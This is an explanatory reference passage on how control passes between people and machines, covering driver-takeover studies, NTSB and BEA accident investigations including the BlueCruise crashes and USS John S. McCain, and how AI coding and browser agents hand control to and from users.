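Most simulator studies of handovers measure how long the driver takes to respond, which is simpler than measuring common knowledge. Zhang and colleagues' 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies is the usual baseline. *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?* (Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues, 2021) summarises it as finding that, on average, drivers took over faster when the situation was more urgent and more slowly when they had been using a tablet or something similar.

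The measured length of a takeover depends heavily on when the experimenter counts it as finished. Wiehr and colleagues cite most of the figures below, and Clark, Stanton and Revell, in *Conditionally and highly automated vehicle handover*, cite those for takeovers without a time limit.

| What the researchers timed | Time after the request |
|---|---|
| First reaction, in a review of 25 studies of urgent takeovers | 2.96 seconds on average |
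| Taking over with no time limit | 1.97 to 25.75 seconds, with a median of 4.56 |
| Taking hold of the controls and confirming with a button | 7 to 8 seconds |
| A first glance at the mirror and instruments | 12 to 15 seconds |
| Regaining stable control of the vehicle | around 40 seconds |

These figures come from different experiments, so they do not follow a single driver. They suggest that drivers can take the controls well before checking their surroundings. The ten seconds that UN rules allow for a response seem long enough for most drivers to grip the wheel, but too short for many to check the mirror and far too short for steady steering.

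The averages also don't show how many drivers miss the deadline, which is what a designer most needs to know. A driver who takes 25.75 seconds to take over at 130 km/h travels 930 metres in that time. This is only a delay if the car can keep driving or stop safely by itself, but if the automation has already disengaged, nobody is driving the car over that distance.

A short takeover time does not show that the driver understands the situation. A driver who grabs the wheel because the vibration startled her can have the same takeover time as one who has looked up and seen the cones ahead and a lorry alongside.

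Drivers who respond faster may understand the situation less well. Wiehr and colleagues report that Gold and colleagues gave drivers either five or seven seconds to take over. Those given five seconds reacted and decided faster but took over less well. So a warning that produces faster responses than another may just be more alarming.

A car can infer something about the driver's hands from takeover time, but very little about her beliefs. An experimenter who wants to measure shared knowledge has to ask about it. For example, the experimenter could freeze the simulator just after the driver grips the wheel and ask her who is steering, what is in the left lane, and whether the car knows that she has seen it. Her answers could then be compared with the simulator's records. The rating scale that De Freitas and colleagues used would suit the third question. Freezing the simulator would interrupt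 the takeover, so the experimenter would need separate trials to measure the quality of the driving that follows.

Clark, Stanton and Revell cite evidence that driving in simulators correlates strongly with driving on roads, but that people perceive less risk in simulators. Volunteers in simulator studies also know they have come to drive, and if they have just practised a takeover, they will expect another. A commuter whose car has not asked them to take over for months may take longer to recognise the request.

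### Warning the driver earlier and giving a reason

Wiehr and colleagues tested telling drivers more before they had to act, as a way to improve their knowledge. The 23 participants, aged 21 to 29, played a number puzzle on a tablet while a simulated car drove itself towards a construction zone. Each of the four drives included a further difficulty, such as another driver swerving or a truck with an unsecured load. The participants had to pause the game, take control and press a button on the steering wheel.

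The researchers compared four ways of making the request:

- *Notification only*: a beep 15 seconds before the construction zone.
- *Advance notice*: a spoken warning at 30 seconds that a request would come in 15 seconds, then the beep.
- *Explanation*: the beep at 15 seconds, followed by a spoken reason.
- *Both*: the warning and the reason at 30 seconds, then the beep.

Participants preferred advance notice and spoken explanations to the beep alone. Advance notice may have appealed to them partly because it gave them 30 seconds to prepare instead of 15. The *Explanation* condition gave them only 15 seconds, and the speech used up some of that time. The published example warns of an erratic red car that has changed lanes three times, suggests that its driver may be ill or drunk, and tells the participant to take over before the construction zone. The English version has 35 words, which take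 about 14 seconds to say at 150 words a minute. The participants heard German, so the exact time differed, but a driver who waited for the end of such a message would have had hardly any time left to act.

If a driver has heard that a takeover request will come in 15 seconds and it doesn't, she has reason to suspect that something has gone wrong. Without advance notice, she can't infer anything from the silence. An explanation of the request gives her knowledge about the road, such as which car to watch. The car has no evidence that she has heard either message until she responds, and pressing the button doesn't show whether she listened to the explanation.

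A stated preference also does not show that the driver knows more. In one behavioural study that Wiehr and colleagues cite, an early sound made participants look at the road more before the handover and stop their other task sooner. In another, an early explanation of a suitable manoeuvre led to faster responses and left more time before a possible collision. Earlier information therefore seems to improve drivers' preparation, but these measures do not show whether drivers know when the car has given up control.

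The sample was also small and unrepresentative. All 23 participants were young adults, and only two had driven with assistance systems before. People who receive such warnings every day might find the longer ones tedious.

### Two drivers in one simulated car

Clark, Stanton and Revell examined what people say to each other at a handover by putting a second person in the machine's place. They fitted a Land Rover simulator with two steering wheels, two displays and two sets of controls. Forty participants, paired with strangers, passed control back and forth about once a minute on a simulated motorway. An experimenter tapped the driver on the shoulder to signal each handover, and the incoming driver pressed a button to take control.

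Each pair completed 36 handovers, six under each of six conditions. In the first and last conditions, they could say whatever they liked. In between, they used four prescribed methods in varying orders. Two methods used a checklist covering the controls, hazards, lane, fuel, speed, exit and next action. In the read-back condition, the outgoing driver stated each item and the incoming driver repeated it. With guided questions, the outgoing driver asked about the items, such as what was in the left lane, and the incoming driver had to look for the answer. With open questions, the incoming driver asked whatever they wanted to know. The fourth method was a 60-second countdown, modelled on a Volvo design, that gave no information about the road.

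In the first free condition, participants exchanged only a notification and a confirmation in 85 percent of handovers, settling who had control without discussing the situation. In the final free condition this fell to 30 percent, and the average number of kinds of information per handover rose from 0.39 to 1.6. Many pairs combined methods, and open questions were especially popular. Nobody used read-back in either free condition.

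Clark and colleagues suggest that training could therefore improve handovers, but the increase might also reflect practice or the participants' feeling that the experimenters wanted to hear more. No group did the two free conditions without the prescribed methods in between, so the study cannot separate these causes.

The table below combines the study's findings with this reference's own account of what each method tells the outgoing driver.

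| Method | What the outgoing driver learns | What the study found |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist with read-back | The other driver heard each item | Higher workload than open questions or the countdown; many complaints |
| Checklist with guided questions | The other driver has found each item herself | Similar workload to read-back; more sideways movement afterwards than with read-back or open questions |
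| Open questions | What the other driver wants to know, and that she is engaged | Low workload; praised for letting drivers choose the information |
| Countdown | Nothing about what the other driver has noticed | Low workload; some drivers called it stressful or unsafe |

Guided questions give the strongest evidence that the receiver understands the road. A driver can repeat "red car in the left lane" without looking, but she normally has to see the car to report it unprompted. Yet this method had the worst effect on driving. For five seconds after the handover, cars moved sideways faster than after read-back or open questions. Clark and colleagues suggest that looking around for answers may be the cause. Drivers may have been watching other traffic instead of their own lane position. Speed changed in much the same way after the handover whichever method drivers used.

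In written comments on read-back, nine participants said that it helped safety, but nine found it frustrating, eight inefficient and six unnecessary. Nobody called the countdown inefficient or frustrating, but eight participants thought it unsafe and seven found it stressful. One participant found the countdown easy but felt "pressure to take over quickly" and did not always check all the information, which is direct testimony that a driver can accept control on time without knowing what is around her.

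Participants in the experiment had little reason to value read-back. Both people were awake and looking at the same road, and the incoming driver had been driving about a minute earlier. They already shared most of the relevant knowledge through joint presence, so repeating it took effort and added little. Clark and Brennan's account of conversation predicts that people will skip confirmation in this situation. A driver who has spent half an hour reading needs much more of the checklist, and there is more reason to check what she has understood if the car recognises speech imperfectly.

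Clark and colleagues based the read-back condition on a 2014 study by Boyd and colleagues, which found that read-back improves the transfer of information in simulated medical emergencies. The driving study measured workload, acceptance, what people said and how they drove, but did not test what the incoming driver knew, so a dislike of read-back does not show that it fails. The study's recommendation that designers find a more efficient form of confirmation is reasonable, but the evidence does not support removing confirmation altogether.

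The button also limits what the study can show about control gaps and overlaps. Pressing it determined which steering wheel worked, whatever the drivers had said, much like the single selector described earlier. A misunderstanding could have more serious effects in a car that infers from a driver's grip whether she has accepted control.

### What drivers believe the car is doing

Tests of mode awareness measure whether drivers know what the automation is doing and what it requires of them. The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* (February 2026) describes tests that Ford carried out in 2018 and 2019 while developing BlueCruise, its hands-free driver assistance system. Ford submitted documents on the tests to the US road safety regulator during an investigation that followed fatal crashes. The public versions are redacted, but the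 newspaper reviewed unredacted ones.

In June 2018, Ford had more than 40 people drive a Cadillac with Super Cruise, a rival system from General Motors, on a highway in Michigan. Eighty percent missed the first flashing green light, which warned them to take back the steering, but they noticed later warnings. One in four drivers also wrongly believed that the system, rather than the driver, was supposed to bring the car back into its lane if the automatic steering failed and the car drifted out.

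With a sample of about 40, the true share of such drivers who would miss the first light could plausibly be from 65 to 90 percent. Even at the lower end, the light alone is almost no evidence that the driver knows about the request. The 80 percent figure counts drivers who missed the first light, not drivers who never learned they had to steer. Most drivers did learn, but late, and mainly from the later warnings. If the steering had failed completely when the light started flashing, neither the car nor these drivers would have been steering until the drivers noticed something else.

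The mistaken belief about drifting is more dangerous than a missed light in one respect, because a louder warning does not necessarily correct it. A driver can notice that the car is leaving its lane and still do nothing because she expects the car to steer back, when the car leaves that correction to her.

Ford found the same confusion in 2019 when it tested its own prototype on Highway 101 in California. Sixty percent of drivers wrongly believed that the system would reposition a vehicle that had veered out of its lane, and more than half did not press the correct cruise control button. When Ford simulated an event that required the driver to take control, 10 percent did not respond to the initial warnings. These figures cannot show whether Ford's prototype was better or worse than its rival's system, because the routes and tests differed.

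Ford told The Wall Street Journal that it improved the dashboard graphics and warning messages before releasing the full system in 2021, and that an eye-tracking camera alerts drivers who look away from the road. It said that novices quickly improved, and that in pre-launch testing nearly 100 percent of participants understood the critical components of the features after a single drive. It also said it had found no signs of confusion in customer feedback or in its research since the launch. General Motors replied that the 2018 results do not reflect its current system or how familiar customers now are with hands-free driving.

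Both companies are right that early tests of novices cannot show how often today's drivers are confused. But Ford's figure of nearly 100 percent does not refute the earlier finding about the light, because a driver can learn what a flashing green light means in a single drive and may still fail to notice it later.

Ford's tests took place on real highways, which avoided some of the artificiality of a simulator, but the participants were still using unfamiliar technology and knew that a carmaker was studying them. Experience should make drivers better at recognising warnings, but it could also make them pay less attention to the road. According to Ford's presentation, participants in the 2018 test worried that they would become "too complacent or lazy behind the wheel".

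## Accident investigations in which control was unclear

In early 2024, two drivers using Ford's BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, and three other people died. Investigators of such accidents can often establish who was controlling a vehicle second by second, but they usually have to infer what each party believed.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated those two crashes and two earlier accidents, involving a drone and a warship, in which control passed between consoles. The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, investigated the loss of Air France 447. Better shared knowledge of who had control could have made a large difference in some of these accidents, but others happened even though everyone was right about who had control.

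### A lever with two meanings

On 25 April 2006, a Predator B, a remotely piloted aircraft, was patrolling the southern US border. Its ground station had two consoles, PPO-1 and PPO-2. Normally the pilot flew from PPO-1 and PPO-2 operated the camera, but either console could fly the aircraft. Both had a "condition lever", whose function depended on whether the console was controlling the aircraft or the camera (Flight Safety Foundation, 2007).

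| Lever position | On the console flying the aircraft | On the console operating the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve and shuts down the engine | Locks the iris |
| Back | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the airflow | Narrows the iris |

The transfer went as follows:

1. The pilot was flying from PPO-1. That console had already given trouble before take-off, when it could not establish a link with the aircraft and a technician switched the main processor cards, according to the Aviation Safety Network.
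2. PPO-1 locked up, and the pilot decided to move control to PPO-2. The checklist required him to match the controls on the two consoles first. He told the NTSB that he was in a "hurry" and did not do so, as AIN's *UA accident investigation yields safety recommendations* (2007) reports.
3. Control passed to PPO-2, whose lever was in the middle position. The fuel valve closed, the engine lost power and the aircraft crashed near Nogales, Arizona.

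The pilot correctly believed that PPO-2 now had control, but he wrongly expected the engine to keep running. He would therefore have learned nothing new from a spoken exchange about who was flying, but looking at the two levers would have revealed the problem. The station's software could also have compared the position of PPO-2's lever with the state of the fuel valve and blocked the transfer until they matched, which would work even when the pilot was in a hurry.

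The NTSB's *Public Meeting of October 16, 2007* (2007) identifies the probable cause as the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of a flight instructor. The pilot was allowed to fly the Predator B only with an instructor in the control station. An instructor might have insisted on the checklist.

Matching the levers would not have fixed the console's repeated, unresolved lockups, which the NTSB listed as a factor in the accident. The NTSB's chairman asked why such lockups were possible when nobody would tolerate them in the cockpit of a crewed aircraft. The lockup forced the pilot into a handover he had not planned, and the NTSB was also concerned about his lack of proficiency in emergency procedures.

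### A destroyer whose steering still worked

The NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* (2019) describes a collision in the Singapore Strait on 21 August 2017. The destroyer was overtaking the tanker while a helmsman steered from one console on the bridge. The crew decided to move thrust control to the neighbouring console, the lee helm, and one of them accidentally moved steering there as well.

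| Stage | Who could steer | What the crew appear to have believed | What could have revealed the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | The helm | The helm is steering | No difference to reveal |
| During the change | The lee helm | Only thrust is moving | An alert at both consoles that steering has moved |
| After the helmsman reports a loss of steering | The lee helm | The steering has failed | A prominent display of which console has the steering |
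| Shortly before the collision | After steering, a backup station away from the bridge | The crew are recovering from a failure | A report of where the rudder is and who is moving it |

Steering control was available throughout, according to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Releases its Analysis of the USS John S. McCain Collision*. The accidental transfer of steering control was possible because the crew were running the system in a backup manual mode, which removed a safeguard against it. The collision happened about three minutes after the reported loss of steering, according to GlobalSpec. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured.

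Only one console at a time could control the rudder, as with the single selector described earlier. This prevented two people from steering at once, but it did not prevent a period when no one was steering, because the person at the lee helm does not seem to have known that he could.

The helmsman's false belief was also unusual, because he thought that nobody could steer the ship, not that somebody else was steering it. Since he believed the steering was broken, he had no reason to ask a colleague to hand it back. The crew treated the problem as a breakdown and brought in after steering, and a brief but significant turn of the rudder to port from there helped to put the ship in the tanker's path.

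The pilots' three-step exchange would not have been enough here, because it depends on somebody intending to hand over control. Nobody intended to hand over the steering, so nobody had a reason to say "You have the steering." The machine has to alert operators to an accidental transfer, or they have to detect it by routinely checking every control after any one of them is transferred.

PassageMaker reproduces the NTSB's findings that the touch-screen design made the operators' errors more likely, and that the written procedures on the bridge did not describe how to transfer control between stations.

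If the crew had known which station had steering control, they would probably have had most of those three minutes to steer. Of the four cases, this one most strongly supports the idea that shared knowledge of who has control prevents accidents. But mismatched port and starboard throttles were also turning the ship, and knowing who had the rudder would not have corrected that. The Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* also criticises the decision to move thrust control in a congested waterway, where there was little time to recover from a mistake.

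The tanker's crew lacked information too. According to Professional Mariner, the destroyer's crew did not follow the emergency procedure for a loss of steering, which included alerting nearby ships. The NTSB found that the tanker's master could not reasonably have recognised the danger before it was too late to manoeuvre. He would have known sooner if the destroyer had radioed him, but the tanker might still not have had time to get clear.

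### Two pilots and one aircraft

Air France 447 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, leaving two copilots at the controls, when ice probably blocked the airspeed probes and the autopilot disconnected. The first two rows below draw on the Flight Safety Foundation, and the rest on the BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

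| Time | Who was controlling | What the pilots appear to have believed | What they said |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects, and the copilot in the right seat takes over | The right-seat copilot is flying | "I have the controls." "All right." |
| Within the next minute | The right-seat copilot, as the aircraft leaves the range in which it can fly normally | The same, but neither understands what the aircraft is doing | Nothing that settles it |
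| 2:11:37 | The left-seat copilot takes priority, and the other takes it back almost at once | Perhaps each thinks that he is flying | "Controls to the left", but nothing when priority goes back |
| About 2:13:45 | Both move their sidesticks | Unclear | "Go ahead, you have the controls" |

"Priority" refers to a button on each sidestick that lets one pilot cut out the other's stick. When neither pilot uses it, the aircraft adds their inputs together.

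On Air France 447, the handover from the autopilot went well by the standard of earlier sections. After a short gap, one pilot announced that he had control and the other acknowledged it, and both were right about who was flying. The aircraft still got into serious trouble within a minute because the pilot in control made the wrong inputs. AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the BEA's sequence of causes, which begins with the inconsistent airspeeds and goes on to "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path."

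Confusion about who was flying may have delayed a recovery, but it did not start the problem. The silent exchange of priority came about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, when the aircraft had already left its normal range.

A better argument for shared knowledge here concerns what the flying pilot was doing. The sidesticks on an Airbus are not linked, so one pilot can hold his stick back without the other stick moving. A commentator in Smithsonian Magazine's *The Verdict on Air France 447* considers this a major contributor to the accident, since a pilot with a traditional control yoke would have noticed at once that his colleague was pulling. This is plausible, because if the left-seat pilot had known that a steady pull on the other stick was keeping the nose high, he would have had a reason to take over earlier and insist on keeping control. But he would also have needed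 to recognise that pulling was wrong, and neither man seems to have understood the aircraft's condition.

Linked controls do not stop pilots from working against each other. Dubois reports in *Conflicting Crew Inputs Caused Air France 777 Incident, BEA Says* that opposing inputs explain the partial loss of control of a Boeing 777 near Paris in April 2022. The 777's two control columns normally move together, so each pilot could feel a force on the column. But neither could tell from the force alone whether it came from the other pilot or from the aircraft, so they still needed to say who was flying.

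### Two cars that did not ask for help

Unlike in the other three cases, no handover was under way in the BlueCruise crashes. BlueCruise is only a driver-assistance system, so the driver remains responsible throughout, even in the hands-free mode that works on selected motorways. A camera on the steering column monitors where the driver is looking, and the car gives an alert if the driver looks away from the road for five continuous seconds.

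The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes two crashes in 2024. In San Antonio, Texas, on 24 February, a driver was following directions to a charging station at 74.7 mph when his Ford hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane. In Philadelphia on 3 March, another driver was travelling at about 72 mph through a work zone with a 45 mph limit when her Ford hit a car that had stopped behind a broken-down one.

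| Time before impact | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| 29 seconds | Alert to look at the road | No alert |
| 26 seconds | No alert | Alert to look at the road |
| 8 seconds | Second alert | No alert |
| Last 5 seconds | Driver looks at the road for 1 second in total; camera system rates him attentive | Camera system records a steady gaze ahead and rates her attentive; a photograph shows her holding what looks like a phone |
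| 0.4 seconds | No record of what the sensors detected | Sensors register a stationary vehicle, with the lowest level of confidence |
| 0.2 seconds or less | No record | Software requests a collision warning, which may never have reached her |

Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered to avoid the crash. The cars were controlling the steering and speed, and the drivers had the authority and the duty to watch for hazards. The NTSB concluded that both drivers were relying too much on the automation. In effect, each driver had left the watching to a car designed on the assumption that the driver was doing it.

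The cars' records of the drivers were also wrong. In San Antonio, the driver looked alternately at the console (for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds) and the road (for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds). A forward glance of 0.2 seconds was enough to restart the five-second timer, so he could have continued this way indefinitely without an alert.

In the Philadelphia investigation, the NTSB put a stand-in driver in the same position in the same model of car and asked him to look at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. The camera system consistently classified him as looking through the windscreen. The software had "high" confidence that the driver in the accident was attentive, but in the terms of epistemic logic, the car did not know whether she was watching the road, because a driver watching a phone produced the same reading.

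### What better monitoring could have done

To meet the stricter tests of Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, a car must alert a driver who has looked away for a total of ten seconds out of thirty, and reset the count only when the driver looks forward for two seconds. The NTSB estimates that the San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash, so such a system would probably have warned him again.

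It is less clear whether another warning would have saved anyone. The driver had already received two in half a minute and gone back to the console after each. An attentive driver would have had a clear view of the Honda for about 12 seconds, and the driver of a car ahead, who was controlling her own speed, saw it and changed lanes. A warning that kept his eyes on the road for even the last five or six seconds might have been enough.

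Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control is designed not to slow down for stationary vehicles, and both cars were going faster than that. The limit exists because at long range the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a car, and braking for no reason is dangerous too. The owner's manual contains general warnings but does not mention this limit. A driver who knew about it would have had a specific reason to watch for stopped traffic.

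The NTSB ruled out lack of familiarity with the system as a factor in both crashes, which goes further than its evidence supports. The San Antonio driver had driven his car for more than 11,000 miles, but that does not show that he knew about a limit missing from the manual. The investigation found no information about the Philadelphia driver's overall familiarity with BlueCruise.

### What no handover procedure could have done

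A car can request a takeover only for a hazard it has detected. The Philadelphia car detected the stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, when it was about 15 metres away, which was too late for a takeover request to help. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect the current generation of automatic emergency braking to respond to a stationary vehicle at night and at motorway speed. The remedy is better detection or a lower speed. At 45 mph, the Philadelphia driver would have had a clear view for nearly eight seconds instead of five, and the car's safety systems would have been more likely to help.

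A new US standard will require emergency braking to activate for stationary vehicles at such speeds, day or night, and most new cars must comply by September 2029. It requires cars to avoid the collision only at speeds up to 62 mph. The NTSB calculates that if the San Antonio car had started braking hard at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph, it would have hit the Honda at about 39 mph instead of 74. The occupants' risk of serious or fatal injury is far lower at 39 mph.

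The Philadelphia driver was also unfit to take control. The NTSB estimates that her blood alcohol was between 0.14 and 0.19 grams per decilitre, around twice the 0.08 at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment. She told police that the car was in "auto drive" and that she had been going no faster than 64 mph. With a clear takeover request, she might have known that she had to drive but still been unable to do so safely.

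The NTSB therefore repeated its recommendation that all new vehicles have equipment that detects an impaired driver and limits or prevents driving. Congress had required a rule on such technology by November 2024, but the road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), missed the deadline.

### The recommendations and Ford's response

The NTSB issued six new recommendations in its report of 31 March 2026. One asks the Department of Transportation for guidelines on designing partial automation. Three ask NHTSA to require better driver monitoring, recorders that capture what the automation was doing, and equipment that notifies manufacturers of crashes. The last two ask Ford to do the following in its new vehicles:

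- detect repeated short glances away from the road, and distinguish a driver who is looking at the road from one who is looking at a phone in front of it
- keep automatic emergency braking switched on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and set tighter limits on speeding

Only the first of these improves the car's information about the driver. The second makes the car safer when that information is wrong, which is sensible given how easily both drivers passed the attention check. Neither covers cars already on the road.

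AutoGuide's *Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes Caused By System's Glaring Limitations* reports that Ford told Reuters it would give the recommendations "serious consideration" and pointed out that one of the drivers was impaired by alcohol. That was the Philadelphia driver; police found no sign of intoxication in the San Antonio driver. Ford maintains that the driver is always responsible for adjusting the speed. ArcaMax reports that BlueCruise does not work above 80 mph, but according to the NTSB, that limit applies only to the hands-free mode. If the driver accelerates past it, the system switches to a hands-on mode that works up to 113 mph.

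The NTSB can only recommend changes, but NHTSA can enforce them. NHTSA's investigation of BlueCruise was still open in spring 2026. Ford plans to introduce a system in 2028 that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. That system will have to detect a stopped car early enough to deal with it or hand over control, because the driver may not be watching.

### Classifying the failures

Five labels cover what went wrong in these cases. Three describe missing information: *settings not shared*, *authority moved without notice* and *no request made*. The other two, *both acting* and *nobody acting*, describe who was controlling as a result, so one accident can have a label of each kind.

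| Case | Missing information | Who was acting | Would knowing who had control have been enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nogales | Settings not shared | One pilot, with a lever in the wrong position | No, he knew |
| *John S. McCain* | Authority moved without notice | Nobody steering, for part of the time | Probably, if the crew had also matched the throttles |
| Air France 447, first minute | Neither pilot understood the aircraft's condition | One pilot, with the wrong inputs | No, both knew |
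| Air France 447, later | Authority moved without notice | Both, at times | It might have helped, but perhaps too late |
| BlueCruise, both crashes | No request made | Nobody responding to the hazard | Not for an impaired driver; perhaps for an attentive one |

The first minute after Air France 447's autopilot disconnected does not fit any of the five labels. The parties correctly agreed on who had control, but the pilot who took over then flew the aircraft badly. An investigator who looked only for confusion about control would miss this failure.

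The remedies also differ. Unmatched settings require a comparison before the transfer, and the machine should alert both stations when authority changes. A missing request is the hardest to remedy, because the machine that should make it has not detected anything to report. Either someone has to monitor independently, or the machine has to move slowly enough to stop for what it detects late.

### Limits of accident evidence

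Investigators opened these cases because they ended badly, so, like the incident reports on read-back errors, the cases cannot show how often a kind of failure happens. Suppose drone pilots transfer control 10,000 times and skip the checklist in 500 of those transfers, and the only crash happens in one of those 500. The accident files would show the skipped checklist in that crash but not the 499 that did no harm. Without data on the other 9,999 transfers, nobody could tell how much the checklist reduces the risk.

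Crash investigations record some successes by chance. Earlier in the San Antonio trip, BlueCruise changed twice from hands-free to hands-on mode and displayed a request for the driver to hold the wheel. Both times, the car detected his hands within two seconds. Those requests worked, and they are on record only because the trip ended in a crash that investigators examined.

The NTSB thinks the national database probably misses some crashes involving partial automation. Ford submitted 35 reports of crashes involving its partial automation between July 2021 and December 2025, but it learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB called. Comparing similar cars with and without the technology avoids part of this problem. The NTSB cites one such study, by the Insurance Institute for Highway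 Safety, which found that partial automation did not lower crash rates beyond what ordinary crash-avoidance systems achieve. But that study counted crashes, so it does not show how well drivers and cars passed control to each other.

The operators' beliefs are the least certain part of all four reconstructions. The San Antonio driver told Ford that he "was definitely paying attention to the road", which the record of his glances contradicts. He may have been lying or may have believed it, since he did keep looking up. The NTSB never interviewed him or the Philadelphia driver. Nobody on Air France 447 survived, so the BEA had to rely on the recorders for evidence of what each pilot thought the other was doing. The Navy has had parts of the *McCain* report redacted, according to the NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight*.

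Hindsight also biases investigators. An investigator who knows that the steering worked will easily see the helmsman's mistake, and will find the available clues more obvious than they were on the bridge. The same bias affects the last column of the *McCain* table, which lists signals that could have revealed the truth. People can miss a signal that is present, as happened with the alerts in San Antonio.

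Machine records are more reliable than memory, but they also have gaps. The module that should have stored what the San Antonio car detected recorded nothing about the crash. Ford suggested that the car had suddenly lost power, although its hazard lights were flashing afterwards. In the Philadelphia crash, the same type of module stored only the two seconds before impact. This was too short to show when the car ahead had swerved out of the way, so investigators could not tell how long the stopped car had been visible to the driver. The NTSB says that without Ford's help and a special tool to read the data, it could not even have established that BlueCruise was on.

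## Handover between AI software agents and their users

An AI agent that works on a computer can keep a full record of its own actions, unlike the car's recorder in the Philadelphia crash. But it often has a much poorer record of its user's actions.

An AI software agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a program that edits files. The model chooses an action, the surrounding software (the harness) carries it out and returns the result, and the model then chooses the next action. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes this loop for Claude Code, a coding agent. The model's only information about the user is what the harness puts into its context, which is the text and images the model works from.

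A control gap usually does less harm here than in a car, because somebody can return to a half-finished program later. Overlaps are a bigger problem, because a user and an agent can change the same files at the same time, with no selector to determine whose changes take effect.

### Asking for approval

In its manual mode, Claude Code asks before it edits a file or runs a command. In plan mode, it proposes a plan without editing the source files. The user can see what the agent intends to do, and the agent receives her answer. But her answer doesn't show whether she read the proposal, because she can give it as absent-mindedly as a driver can tap a screen.

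Anthropic treats a user's silence differently depending on what the agent asked. A request for permission, including approval of a plan, stays open until the user answers. A multiple-choice question also stays open by default, but the user can set a time limit of one, five or ten minutes. When the time runs out, the harness submits any options she has already selected and notifies the model that she may be away, and the model then uses its own judgment. Silence therefore has an agreed meaning, as it does under a lost-link plan, but the user cannot be sure what the model will choose.

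According to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*, ChatGPT asks the user to confirm immediately before it sends sensitive information, and explains what it will send, where and why. It does this even if the user has already approved the website or the task. The user can then judge the current situation, which may have changed since the earlier approval.

In Claude Code's auto mode, now the usual starting mode, a classifier reviews most actions and blocks risky ones instead of asking the user. The software developer Simon Willison prefers this to constant approvals, because people who have to click "OK" every few steps stop paying attention. I think he is right about attention, but fewer prompts also give users fewer chances to notice that the agent has misunderstood them.

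### Interrupting the agent

Suppose an agent is deleting old records from a remote database, and the user remembers that she needs the ones from March. In Claude Code, she can type a correction and press Enter, but the model reads it only after the running actions have finished. Claude Code shows the message as queued, so she knows that the model has not read it yet. If she presses Escape instead, Claude Code cancels the running action and the agent waits for instructions.

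Pressing Escape does not restore deleted records. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it and can restore that copy later, but it cannot undo actions on remote systems.

Restoring files can also create a misunderstanding. Anthropic lets users restore the code, the conversation or both. If a user restores only the code, the conversation still describes edits that no longer exist.

### Taking over the browser and handing it back

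An agent that is stuck may ask its user to take over. For example, a reviewer for Android Authority asked OpenAI's ChatGPT agent to buy pizza ingredients from Walmart. The website displayed a test that required a human to hold down a button, so the agent asked the reviewer to take control briefly.

OpenAI has since withdrawn that product. According to its documentation, *ChatGPT agent*, the system captured no screenshots while the user controlled the browser. When she returned control, the agent tried to continue "from the prior workflow state". The lack of screenshots protected her passwords but also hid everything else she did. If she signed in and then removed something from the shopping basket, the agent would detect the removal only by checking the basket again.

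The replacement is a browser on a remote computer. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a separate sign-in form that hides the username and password from the model. The user can also take over the whole browser through a link. The promise of privacy covers only the form, so the user can't tell from this how much the agent will know about what she does during a takeover. She may then not mention a change because she assumes the agent saw it.

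How much the user can observe of the agent also depends on the product. According to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, she can follow and annotate pages in the browser inside the desktop app. The remote browser keeps working after she closes her computer, so when she returns, she has to rely on what the conversation shows.

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research system in which the agent gives up control as soon as the user acts in the shared browser. The interface then displays a message saying that she is in control and asking her to notify the agent of any changes. This makes her responsible for keeping the agent informed, which works if she remembers to do it and knows which changes matter.

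### Continuing from an outdated picture

Suppose an online shop keeps its pre-tax prices in one file and calculates the customer's total in another. The owner asks a coding agent to add 20 percent tax at the checkout. The agent reads both files and proposes multiplying the total by 1.2, and the owner approves.

1. While the agent is writing tests, she interrupts it. She has a new price list that already includes tax, and she pastes it into the price file. An item that was £100 is now £120.
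2. She types "carry on". She means that the agent should finish the job with the new prices, but its context contains the old prices and an approved plan.
3. The agent multiplies the total by 1.2, and the customer pays £144. The tests pass, because they check only that the checkout adds 20 percent.

The owner and the agent were both right throughout about who had control. But the receiver took over with the wrong settings, as with the drone at Nogales.

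Developers have built several safeguards against agents relying on outdated versions of files. *assistant edit tool*, a change to the code editor Zed, gives the model a list headed "These files changed since last read:". Feldman, in *Fix stale edits*, made an agent's edit fail if the file had changed since the agent last read it. Anthropic's Claude Code also used to reject such edits, but it now allows them if the passage to be replaced still matches the file exactly and unambiguously. It then tells the model that the file contains other changes.

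Checking the file the agent is about to edit would not help the shop, because the owner never changed the checkout file. A list of changed files would be more useful, since it would include the price file. Claude Code also adds a note to the context when a file the model has read changes on disk, but the model still has to open the file and work out that the plan is now wrong.

| Confirmation | What it establishes | Does it repair the picture? |
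|---|---|---|
| The owner says "carry on" | The agent may resume | No |
| The agent repeats the approved plan | It still has the plan | Only if she notices the conflict |
| The harness lists the price file as changed | The agent can know that the file is different | Only if the agent reads it and sees what follows |
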